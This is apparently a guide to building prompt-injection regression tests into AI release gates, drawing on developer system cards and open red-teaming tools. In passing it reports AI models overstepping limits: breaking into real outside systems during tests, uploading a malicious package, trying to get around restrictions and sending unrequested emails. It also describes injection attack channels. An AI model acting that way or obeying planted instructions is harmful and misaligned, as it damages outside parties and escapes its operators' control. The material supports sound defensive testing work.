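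For a release gate, a missed regression often does more harm than a false alarm, which may only mean running more tests. One compromise is to flag channels at the uncorrected 5% threshold and then retest them with new runs. If a regression counts as confirmed only when the retest also meets the 5% threshold, the chance of a confirmed false alarm among twelve unchanged channels falls to about 3%. But if each stage has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The team can partly make up for this by using more runs in the retest, which is practical if few channels are flagged.

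### When one success is enough to block

Some harms are so serious that a team may decide to block a release after one successful attack, even if the ASR across the suite has fallen. For example, a planted email might get an assistant to send out the user's passwords. The gate treats such a case separately and allows no observed successes. This limit is absolute and doesn't test for regression, since the old version may have had the same weakness without anyone noticing.

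A single successful run proves that the attack can work, so it needs no significance test, only a check that the judge or the scoring code did not make a mistake. A pass is much weaker evidence, because an attack that works in 1% of runs has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. To be 95% sure of seeing it succeed at least once, the team needs about 300 runs of that case.

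More runs also make it harder for any version to pass. Suppose a team has 50 serious cases, each with an attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and runs each case 20 times. Even if the new version is exactly as safe as the old one, there is a 63% chance that at least one attack will succeed in the 1,000 runs. How strict a rule of zero successes is therefore depends on the number of runs, which the team has to specify. Rerunning a failed case until it passes would defeat the rule, because an attack that works only occasionally will eventually fail.

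If the host itself blocks such an action, the team can test that restriction with ordinary code, and the result doesn't depend on how often the model obeys the attacker.

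## What have AI developers published about testing before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a long safety report, with each major model. In September 2026, both companies' cards compared a new model's resistance to prompt injection with that of earlier ones. But the prompt injection sections of those cards don't give a score that the model had to reach, so readers can't tell whether a worse result would have delayed the model's release.

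A test is a release gate only if the developer refuses to launch a model until it passes. A developer may instead run the test just to report the result at launch, or may weigh the result with other evidence when deciding whether to launch.

### What OpenAI runs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations", which the company introduced, along with a period of restricted use, before making Astra models more widely available to its own staff as coding agents. They test how the model itself behaves, such as whether it stays within the limits people set. They are a gate for wider internal use, not public release. The card's section on internal deployment doesn't list the tests or the scores needed to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether a poor prompt injection result would have held the model back.

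OpenAI also uses regression testing to make sure that Astra resists jailbreaks from previous testing periods, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This is similar to saving successful attacks to test the next version, but the tests described are for jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. The overview doesn't give the number of attacks or the result that would count as a failure.

The card gives more detail on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacking models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, and Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra can't have scored this well just by learning patterns in that attacker's prompts. The size of the improvement is still hard to interpret because, as on the Gray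 Swan benchmark, attacks written against older models favour a new one.

OpenAI reports two tests for prompt injection. In its own test, which uses GPT-Red, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the attack success rate (ASR) fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In the other test, which used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's benchmark, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario fell only about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

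The two tests count attempts differently, which may explain part of this gap. Training may explain more of it, because the internal test uses GPT-Red's attacks and OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, continuing the approach it had developed with GPT-Red.

A third test resembles prompt injection, though OpenAI reports it under alignment, as a test of unwanted communication between agents. The agent gets a browsing task and can find a simulated message board on which other agents appear to have left instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. Among runs in which the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11%, and Astra and GPT-6 Luna in none. (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released after Astra.)

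OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure does not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. But it is far above the 3.77% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on indirect injections. A customer who read only the card's prompt injection section would not learn about a channel on which the older model did very badly.

### What Anthropic runs

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, Anthropic ran "largely the same" agentic safety suite that it had used for Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. It tested the final snapshot, the model as it stood at the end of training. This is good practice for a release gate because further training could change the result.

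The injection tests cover coding, tool use, operating a graphical interface and browsing. Anthropic and OpenAI have differed on reporting these separately since at least February, when VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card did so and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 did not. Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark was 1.0% overall, but 4.1% when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

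For the coding test, Gray Swan trains an attacking program against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones. This tests all the new models against the same program, but the program has not been adapted to the newest model's weaknesses.

Anthropic runs most evaluations itself but also engages outside evaluators, and their findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. It doesn't state how much weight the injection results carry in those decisions. Anthropic manually checked every attack that succeeded in the browsing test and concluded that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. It released the model while still working on fixes for them. A release gate that allowed no successful attacks would have blocked the model, at least if the test was run without the usual safeguards.

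### What Google describes

Google presents its injection testing as continuous. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, describes ongoing tests of Gemini with adaptive attacks. For Workspace, its office software, Google also looks for new kinds of attack through internal and external programmes and catalogues what it finds.

In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Google explains that it measures an attack's success over a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. An attack that works only in the conversation it was written for scores low. A team could do something similar in a release suite by placing each saved attack in several different inboxes or documents.

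Google DeepMind (2025) also trained Gemini on injections from an automated attacker, and reports that this lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting normal tasks. Continuous testing of this kind can find attacks between releases, which testing only before launch can't.

### Would a bad score stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish thresholds for some other risks. A model can cross a threshold and still launch, because the thresholds mainly determine which safeguards it needs. OpenAI's card lists numerical thresholds for several biology tests. On one that covers solving problems in virology experiments, GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%, above the 31% threshold for High capability. OpenAI treats the model as High capability in biology and released it with the safeguards it uses for that level. Astra reached Critical, a higher level, in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released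 it with stronger protections.

Anthropic has published a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also win and exploit people's trust. A version of Fable 5.1 with reduced safety training scored in the range associated with this tier. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the model was close to the maximum score and the targets were simulated people. The fully trained model refused the tasks, and Anthropic released it.

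Critics have questioned how much such thresholds constrain a developer. Anthropic released the next version in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and argued that the company gathers a lot of data on catastrophic risks, then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold. The cards give no threshold for prompt injection, so the same question is harder to answer there.

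A reasonable argument against publishing an absolute limit for injection is that the score depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on had an attack success rate of 0.3% against Gray Swan's earlier coding attacker. In the same 40 scenarios, the rate was 19.47% against a stronger version of the attacker. With a 5% limit, the model would have passed the first test and failed the second. A limit relative to an earlier model avoids this problem because both models can face the same attacker, but the developer has to choose which earlier model to use.

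### Scores of successive versions

The table compares newer models with older ones on the same test. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that fail, so the table converts those figures into attack success rates.

| Older model | Newer model | Test | ASR, older | ASR, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% | 2.87% |
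| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from a news report, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). It fits OpenAI's statement that the model is substantially more robust than its predecessor, though the fall from 3.77% to 2.87% is modest.

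The newer model did better in every row. Developers may keep working on a model until it beats the last one, which is what a gate is meant to achieve, or better training methods may have produced the gains without a gate. Published scores can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only the models that shipped.

The Gray Swan rows also allow a rough comparison between companies, since OpenAI's 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's 1,804 come from the same competitions. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, well below Astra's 8.5%. Anthropic's own comparison came out two days before Astra. Among the other developers' models in it, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2%, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

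### Why scores from different cards can't be paired

Each pair of scores in the table comes from a single test. Comparing scores from different cards can show a regression that never happened. Anthropic retested Fable 5 for its September card and found a coding ASR of 9.70%, compared with 9.26% for Fable 5.1. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the June card for a Fable 5 rate of 0.41%. Comparing that figure with Fable 5.1's September score would wrongly suggest a more than twentyfold rise.

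The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 partly explains the change. Anthropic first included the fallback in its September tests, where Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of Fable 5's coding requests. But Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of only 2.09% in the June card, so the fallback doesn't fully account for the change. The attacks may also have been stronger in September, or the requests that triggered the fallback may have contained the more effective attacks.

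Anthropic also changed the Gray Swan benchmark for the September card. It stopped reporting scores for some older models that attackers had targeted in recent competitions, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The new scores therefore can't be compared with those on the smaller version. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests, and adds that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

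An old model can be compared safely with a new one only if the developer reruns the old model on the current test. Both companies do this for some recent models. Customers who still use a model that the latest card leaves out have to run the comparison themselves.

### When an upgrade is weaker

Anthropic correctly reports that Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test, but customers might have been using other models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt for four Claude models, with thinking on and without Anthropic's additional checks for prompt injection.

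| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% | 56.87% |
| Operating a graphical interface | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% | 2.64% |

Against the earlier coding attacker, a customer who moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would have seen the attack success rate (ASR) more than triple. Anthropic discloses this and attributes almost all of the increase to the fallback. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack differed less, at 27 of 40 for Opus 5 and 31 of 40 for Fable 5.1. The move would therefore have mattered most against an attacker with only a few attempts. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 did much worse than Fable 5.1.

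The small rise in browsing, about six more successes in 1,100 attempts, is not evidence of a decline.

Switching to a cheaper model can also make a product more vulnerable to prompt injection. GPT-6 Sol is newer and cheaper than Astra, but on this test indirect injections succeeded against it about 14 times as often (2.87% of attempts, compared with 0.21%). It still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some cheaper models resist prompt injection better than more expensive ones, though. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives indirect attack success rates for the GPT-5.6 family of 3.77% for Sol (the most expensive), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sonnet 5, which is cheaper than Opus 5, had the lowest attack success rate of the four Claude models in coding and browsing. It did worse than Opus 5 when operating a graphical interface, where attacks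 succeeded in 4 of 14 scenarios, compared with 1 of 14 for Opus 5. A team can't predict from price or release date which model will be safer for its product.

### Declines that developers have disclosed

Developers publish some unfavourable results. Anthropic tested whether the model behind Fable 5.1 refuses harmful requests while operating a computer, using the same 112 tasks as for Opus 5. The refusal rate was 85.71%, down from 93.75% for Opus 5. The test measures misuse by the user rather than prompt injection, but Anthropic released the model despite the lower score.

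Anthropic also describes the new model as a slight regression from Opus 5 in its automated audit of overall behaviour. The new model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The audit concerns people who misuse the model, but the change also matters for prompt injection because attackers plant false approvals in tickets and emails. A team that upgrades from Opus 5 therefore has a reason to add test cases with false approvals.

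OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol by simulating how each would handle about 50,000 real coding tasks from its own staff. Minor problems fell overall from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%, but flags for exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) increased. These flags concern the model's own behaviour, not attacks, but an agent more willing to send data out could make a successful injection more harmful.

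In its card, OpenAI dismisses some other lower scores, such as GPT-6 Sol's on requests related to extremism, as not statistically significant. Without a confidence interval and a stated margin, the lack of significance doesn't show that the model is no worse.

The company also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

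### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models require developers to have and publish a process for managing serious risks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. The prompt injection section of the Fable 5.1 card doesn't mention the framework or any legal minimum.

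California's act has been in force since January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

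None of these provisions, as described there, requires a test for prompt injection or sets a maximum attack success rate. A developer might have to report an injection that caused a sufficiently serious incident, but only after the harm had occurred. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed an injection gate only if the developer had chosen to include one in its published framework.

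## How can a software team build such a suite into its release process?

A team that builds on another company's model can't retrain it and may not control when it changes, but the team can decide which changes to test, which results block a release and how to return to the previous version. Most public guidance is based on continuous integration (CI), in which a server tests every proposed code change and blocks those that fail.

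### Which changes should trigger the tests?

A model upgrade is the clearest case for running the suite again before release. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer's agent that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Its resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71%, so attacks succeeded almost five times as often. The successful attacks arrived in retrieved documents, and Zang attributes the fall to the newer model following instructions more literally. An output classifier, stricter rules for tools and a new system prompt fixed the problem. Zang doesn't give the number of attacks, and works for Promptfoo, which makes testing software.

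Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* recommends running a fixed set of cases after every change to a prompt, model or retrieval component. Changes to the rest of the host can matter just as much, and different changes need different tests.

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model version or alias | The full suite on the old and new versions |
| System prompt | A small set at once, then the full suite before release |
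| Tool or connector | New cases for the channel it opens, then the full suite |
| File parser | Hidden and disguised text in every file type it reads |
| Filter | Attacks, plus harmless text that resembles them |
| Permission default | Every attack that could use the newly allowed action |

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) suggests adding a new tool or data source and its test in the same pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review). Reviewers can then see whether the new tool or source has any tests.

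If the test suite runs only when certain files change, it will miss changes elsewhere. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes an example that runs only when someone edits the prompts or the test configuration. A team that copied it could add an email connector without running any tests.

An application's behavior can change even if the team doesn't touch the code. A provider can point an alias, such as a model name ending in "latest", to a newer model, and the owner of an outside tool can rewrite its description. Promptfoo's guide also shows a daily scheduled scan, which could catch such changes. But its examples cache responses for up to 24 hours to reduce costs, so a scheduled run needs to request fresh ones.

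### What the open tools cover

Several free tools can run injection tests automatically, but none of them comes with a complete suite for a particular product.

| Tool | Channels | Disguised instructions | Split instructions | Left to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Tool results in its version of AgentDojo, or any the team builds | Depends on the suite | Depends on the suite | A realistic copy of the product |
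| promptfoo | Web pages, and text inserted into a prompt | Encodings, look-alike characters, images, audio and video | Attacks spread over a conversation | Most other channels |
| garak | Planted text within a single prompt | Encoding, paraphrase and translation | Little help with separate documents | Tests of the full agent |
| PyRIT | Whole applications, including through a browser | Programs that convert the text | Attacks spread over a conversation | Goals, scoring and review |
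| RAMPART | Any source the team connects | Generated variants and Word files | Several sources at once | Connections to the agent and its data |

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. UK AISI lists more than 200 ready-made benchmarks for it, including the AgentDojo suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, so a team can start testing a model quickly. AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks will still differ from the team's own product.

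OpenAI has announced that it is acquiring Promptfoo and will continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists many encodings but warns that static disguises are easy to detect and that model developers have often fixed the weaknesses they exploit. The only strategy it lists for indirect injection tests agents that browse the web. In *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy*, Promptfoo's server hosts the test page and records any request that carries data out, while a judge scores attacks with other goals. The agent has to reach that server, so the test is hard to run on a closed network. A separate plugin, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection*, tests untrusted text that a developer inserts into a prompt, such as a user's name.

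NVIDIA maintains garak, now at version 0.18.0. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak has more than 190 probes (sets of test prompts for particular weaknesses) and collects five answers per prompt by default. Its developers say in the *FAQ* that its scores have no scientific validity and that scores from different probes can't be compared. *Garak Valuta*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes that garak has only a few indirect injection cases for document search and one probe for agents. Garak is more useful for a quick check of a model or filter than for approving a finished assistant.

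Microsoft maintains both PyRIT and RAMPART. The *PyRIT* page lists version 1.2.1 and describes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework. Rubinlake dates PyRIT's first stable version to July 2026. RAMPART builds on PyRIT but is for engineers who want to run injection tests alongside their other tests. The *RAMPART* page still lists version 0.1.0, so the tool's interface may change.

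A RAMPART test places text in a data source, waits for the source to index it, sends the agent a harmless request, checks what the agent did and removes the text. Microsoft's *XPIA* guide (XPIA is its term for indirect injection) says the cleanup runs even if the test crashes, so that text from one test doesn't affect the next. If RAMPART has access only to the agent's answers and not its tool calls, it changes a "safe" result to "undetermined". Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* says the team has to write the code that places text in its own mailboxes or document stores.

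Instructions split across several documents need the most work from the team. Promptfoo's strategies include attacks spread over a conversation but none spread over several documents. RAMPART can place text in several sources at once, but the team has to decide what each part contains and how to score the result. A narrower tool, raginject, writes test documents into the team's own document store and checks whether a search retrieved them. This check helps show whether a split attack failed only because the agent received just one part.

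### Settings that change what a pass means

An example gate from Promptfoo requires a 95% pass rate, calculated as passes divided by passes plus failures, so runs that end in an error don't count. If 60 of 100 cases crashed and the other 40 passed, the pass rate would be 100%.

Microsoft's *CI Integration* guide for RAMPART counts errors against the pass rate. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal from China Mobile, counts late responses as failures. Both rules make a gate safer, but an outage at the model provider will then block releases until someone reruns the tests.

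RAMPART's guide also gives an example that runs a case ten times and requires at least eight safe runs. If runs are independent, the software would pass about 93% of the time against an attack that works 10% of the time, and about 38% of the time against one that works 30% of the time. This pass rule may be acceptable for an attack that changes the tone of a summary, but not for one that sends out passwords.

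According to the same guide, any unsafe run fails the whole group, which contradicts the 80% rule. Before relying on the gate, a team should test it on a known mix of safe and unsafe results.

Test software can change between releases too. Promptfoo's examples download the newest version each time, so a score might change because the attacks or the scoring changed. Langfuse (2026) shows a gate that pins the test set to an exact version. The team should pin the versions of the test software and the judge in the same way.

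### Layers of testing

No single run can be both quick enough for every code change and thorough enough for a release. Published advice supports several layers.

| When | What runs | If something fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant change | A small fixed set and checks of the host's restrictions | The server blocks the change |
| Before release | The full grid of channels and forms, plus clean tasks | The gate blocks the release |
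| At regular intervals | Adaptive attacks | A person reviews the result and saves real successes |
| After release to a few users | Monitoring | The team limits the agent or restores the old version |

The small set should include attacks that have worked before and at least one case for every channel. It should also test restrictions that the host enforces with ordinary code, because these tests are quick and give the same result each time.

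*Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows how much such restrictions can matter. Six small open models each attempted the same fifteen tasks three times. Each model obeyed planted instructions in zero to six of twelve attempts, but no email left the company. A typical gate, requiring 90% resistance and 75% success on ordinary tasks, would have passed two of the six models. One of those two tried to send a quarterly report to an outside auditor, but the tool server rejected the email.

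Mikhalev concludes that gates based only on the model's behaviour test the wrong layer. But the restrictions did not prevent all harm, since the models sent 47 unrequested emails to colleagues inside the company. Twelve attempts are also too few to judge a model, because one that obeyed 20% of planted instructions would pass the 90% limit about 27% of the time. A team needs to test both the restrictions and the model.

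The team runs the full suite on the complete configuration that will ship. Adaptive tests are better run less often because their results need more interpretation. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* recommends running PyRIT nightly or before a release, with a security engineer reviewing the findings, and advises against letting it block releases while its scores vary between runs. Han and colleagues recommend monthly or quarterly inspections even for agents in their lowest risk category.

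Microsoft and Promptfoo both support turning successful attacks into permanent regression tests. The team also needs held-back cases, since Jackson and Khan warn that tests stop measuring anything general once developers make changes to pass them.

After the full suite passes, Zang recommends trying the new version on a sample of real traffic in a staging environment, a copy of the product without real users. The team can then give it to a small share of users. Zang also advises logging which documents the agent retrieved, which tools it called and whether the host allowed each call. Repeated blocked calls or calls to unusual destinations should raise an alert. The team can then switch the agent to a mode without tools or pass its work to a person.

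A first week without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because few users may have encountered an attack. Monitoring is more useful for limiting the damage from attacks that the suite missed.

The team needs to keep the old model identifier, system prompt, host version and filter settings together so that it can roll back quickly. Restoring only the model could create a combination that nobody has tested. Even a full rollback won't remove a malicious instruction that the new version saved to memory, so the team should also inspect or clear memories written since the release.

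### Keeping tests away from real systems

When an injection succeeds during a test, the agent carries out the attack. If it has a real mailbox, it may send real data to a real address, so tests need fake accounts, a fake mail server and credentials that don't work anywhere else. Using a different fake password in each test case also helps testers trace a leak to its source.

UK AISI explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where the agent's tools run, and sends commands into it. The keys for the model service can therefore stay outside too. One of Inspect's two built-in options uses Docker containers, and the other runs tools in the same file system as the test. UK AISI recommends the second only if the whole test is already inside another sandbox. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists more sandboxes, some of which other organisations maintain, so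 a team should check who maintains the one it uses.

A container that isolates files can still have a route to the internet. Promptfoo advises restricting outbound network access, and Mikhalev ran the six models in a cluster with no internet route.

This isolation failed in several incidents in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed a similar incident.

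These tests covered hacking rather than injection, but an agent that obeys an injected instruction could use the same open connection. Anthropic later found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company reports that it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

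Before each run, the test program should check that the sandbox has no outside connection, since telling a model that its environment is simulated doesn't isolate it. The program should try to reach a harmless outside address that the team controls, and stop if it succeeds. It should do this from inside the sandbox, because the part that calls the model may need a connection.

Han and colleagues would require test systems to be physically separate from production systems, and would allow only synthetic attack samples without working exploits. The test records need protection too. Rubinlake notes that PyRIT's database may contain harmful prompts and leaked data.

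### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team is moving its email and document assistant from Model A to Model B. It writes 100 scenarios for each combination of four channels and three forms, then runs each scenario once with each model. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100, first for Model A and then for Model B.

| Channel (invented results) | Whole | Split | Disguised |
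|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | 6 → 1 | 9 → 4 | 14 → 8 |
| Attached PDF | 8 → 2 | 10 → 5 | 12 → 7 |
| Shared documents | 7 → 2 | **5 → 19** | 13 → 8 |
| Saved notes | 5 → 2 | 6 → 4 | 9 → 6 |

The team chose four rules before the test:

- The 95% confidence interval for the change in the overall attack success rate (ASR) must rule out a rise of 2 percentage points or more.
- No cell may show a rise larger than chance explains, after correction for twelve comparisons.
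- No attack that seeks passwords may succeed in a separate set of 300 runs.
- The interval for clean utility must rule out a fall of 3 points or more.

Model B passes the overall rule easily. The ASR falls from 8.7% to 5.7%, and the interval for the drop runs from 1 to about 5 points. None of the password attacks succeeds. Clean utility rises from 88% to 91% on 400 tasks, and the interval rules out a fall of more than about 1 point.

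The gate blocks the release because of split instructions in shared documents. This attack works only on Model B in 16 scenarios and only on Model A in two. If Model B were no worse, a result at least this uneven would occur about 0.07% of the time, well below the corrected threshold of about 0.4%.

According to the run records, Model B opens more of the shared documents and combines their contents better. The team adds a rule to the host that lets the assistant send files only to addresses the user has typed. This changes the host, so the team reruns the whole suite. Successful attacks in the problem cell fall to 4, no other cell rises, and clean utility is 90%, which still passes. The developers had read the 16 attacks before writing the fix, so they also run 100 new split scenarios. Six succeed on the old version and five on the new one, and the team releases the new version.

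A gate that checked only the average would have released Model B without the fix. The rule for single cells would still have allowed a rise from 5 successes to 9, although the ASR would have nearly doubled.

### When the provider retires the old model

Zang advises teams to name an exact model version in their settings instead of using an alias. This lets them decide when to upgrade, but only until the provider withdraws the old version.

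Arthur, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, recommends treating a forced migration to a new model as an experiment. The team keeps the test cases and scoring the same, changes only the model, and examines each case that the new model fails. Arthur also advises adjusting the prompt to suit the new model. A team that does this needs to run the tests again, because the first results apply only to the old prompt.

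The comparison has to start while both models are available. Once the old model is retired, the team can't rerun it on new attacks or return to it if the new version fails in use. The staged release therefore has to finish before the retirement date, or the team needs another tested model as a fallback.

If no replacement passes in time, the team can reduce what the product does. In the example, it could stop the assistant from reading documents that outsiders can edit, or from sending files without approval. Users would temporarily lose a feature but would not be exposed to the weakness the test found.

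### Exceptions and urgent fixes

Sometimes a team will decide to release a version that has failed a rule. It should record that decision where the gate can read it, with at least:

- the failed rule, the channel and form affected, and the measured result
- the reason for releasing anyway
- any temporary protection, such as a disabled tool
- the person responsible for the repair
- the date on which the exception expires.

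When that date passes, the gate should block further releases until someone fixes the problem or approves a new exception. The exception should cover only the failure listed in it. The team should also compare later versions with the last version that passed, or the worse score will become the new standard.

Developers may object to a gate because a full suite can take hours, which may be too long for a team responding to an attack in progress. The fastest safe response is often to disable a connector or restore a configuration that has already passed, and the team can do either without waiting for a full run.

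A new fix can stop one attack and let others through, as Anthropic's change to its auto mode classifier did. In a real emergency, the team can run the small set, release the fix under an exception that expires within a day or two, and start the full suite immediately. Microsoft recommends checking that a fix holds against variants of the original attack, a step that an engineer in a hurry could easily skip.

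## How does a suite lose its value, and how is it kept current?

A suite can stop catching bad releases even if nobody edits it. Newer models may pass every case, or developers may have trained them on similar attacks. Thousands of cases may turn out to be versions of the same few attacks. If someone edits the suite but keeps its name, readers may unknowingly compare scores from two different tests.

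### When every model passes

In September 2026, OpenAI retired two injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Both planted known attacks in the results that tools return to the model, and the second used stronger attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the system card, reports Connectors scores of 99.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores this close don't help developers choose between models. High scores also don't show that a model is safe, since attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark.

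The reason for retiring the second test is harder to check. The security company NeuralTrust reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0% on function-calling in June, so about 9% of attacks still worked. GPT-6 Astra may now stop those attacks, but OpenAI did not publish its score.

Training can also saturate a fixed test while other attacks still work. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to give system, developer, user and tool messages different priority. The trained model saturated an internal fixed test of injections against agents. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, training raised robustness from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about 12% of the time. These attacks tested instruction priority more broadly, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

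Whether a test is saturated can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. But the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 on that test was low with one attempt and above 60% with a hundred. Before retiring a test, a team can allow more attempts to see whether the models' scores differ again.

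A saturated test can still catch a relapse. Suppose the old version resists all 100 cases in a set. If the new version's ASR rises to 10%, it has about a 98% chance of failing at least five cases, which is enough for a significant result in a one-sided paired test. If its ASR rises to only 3%, that chance is about 18%, so the set can reliably catch only a large relapse. Zang describes such a relapse when a customer moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

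The team should report the saturated cases separately, because they can hide a change in the rest. If 400 of 500 cases never fail, a rise in ASR from 10% to 20% on the other 100 raises the overall ASR only from 2% to 4%. The team should also occasionally run the saturated cases on an old model that used to fail them. If that model now passes, the planted text may no longer be reaching it, as happened in the benchmark that Shaw audited.

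### When the model has trained on the attacks

OpenAI has used automated attackers to train each production model since GPT-5.3. Developers keep some attackers or scenarios out of training to test whether a model's resistance to prompt injection extends beyond the attackers it was trained against.

| What the developer holds back | What the test can show | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Whether the model resists attacks from another source | Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of Astra |
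| The scenarios | Whether resistance carries over to new tasks | Anthropic's browser tests |
| The tasks and the model version used to develop the attacks | Whether the model resists attacks developed separately from its training | The fixed test set that Guo and colleagues built |
| The whole test, written after training ended | Whether good behaviour extends to a situation the developer had not yet tested | OpenAI's test of whether Astra respects warnings |

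Guo and colleagues also tested their model on attacks from three sources outside its training: an attack strategy set aside for testing, a separate attacking model, and people. The model's robustness to these attacks improved significantly.

The held-out attackers that OpenAI describes for Astra wrote jailbreaks, not injections. One set converses with the model over several turns, and OpenAI calls it quite different from the attackers used in training. For injections, OpenAI reports GPT-Red's average success in held-out environments. But earlier models in the GPT-5.6 and Astra line had trained against GPT-Red or its precursors, so the Gray Swan benchmark is a more independent check.

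A test written after a model's training ended can't have influenced that training, but this holds for only one model, because the developer can use what it learns from the test to train the next one. In OpenAI's warnings test, which isn't about prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had written after training.

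Overlap makes a test harder for the model, not easier, when the attacker has seen the test. This happens in Gray Swan's evaluation, which uses the same 40 scenarios that its coding attacker was trained on. A report should therefore state separately what the attacker and the model had seen.

### When thousands of attacks are mostly the same

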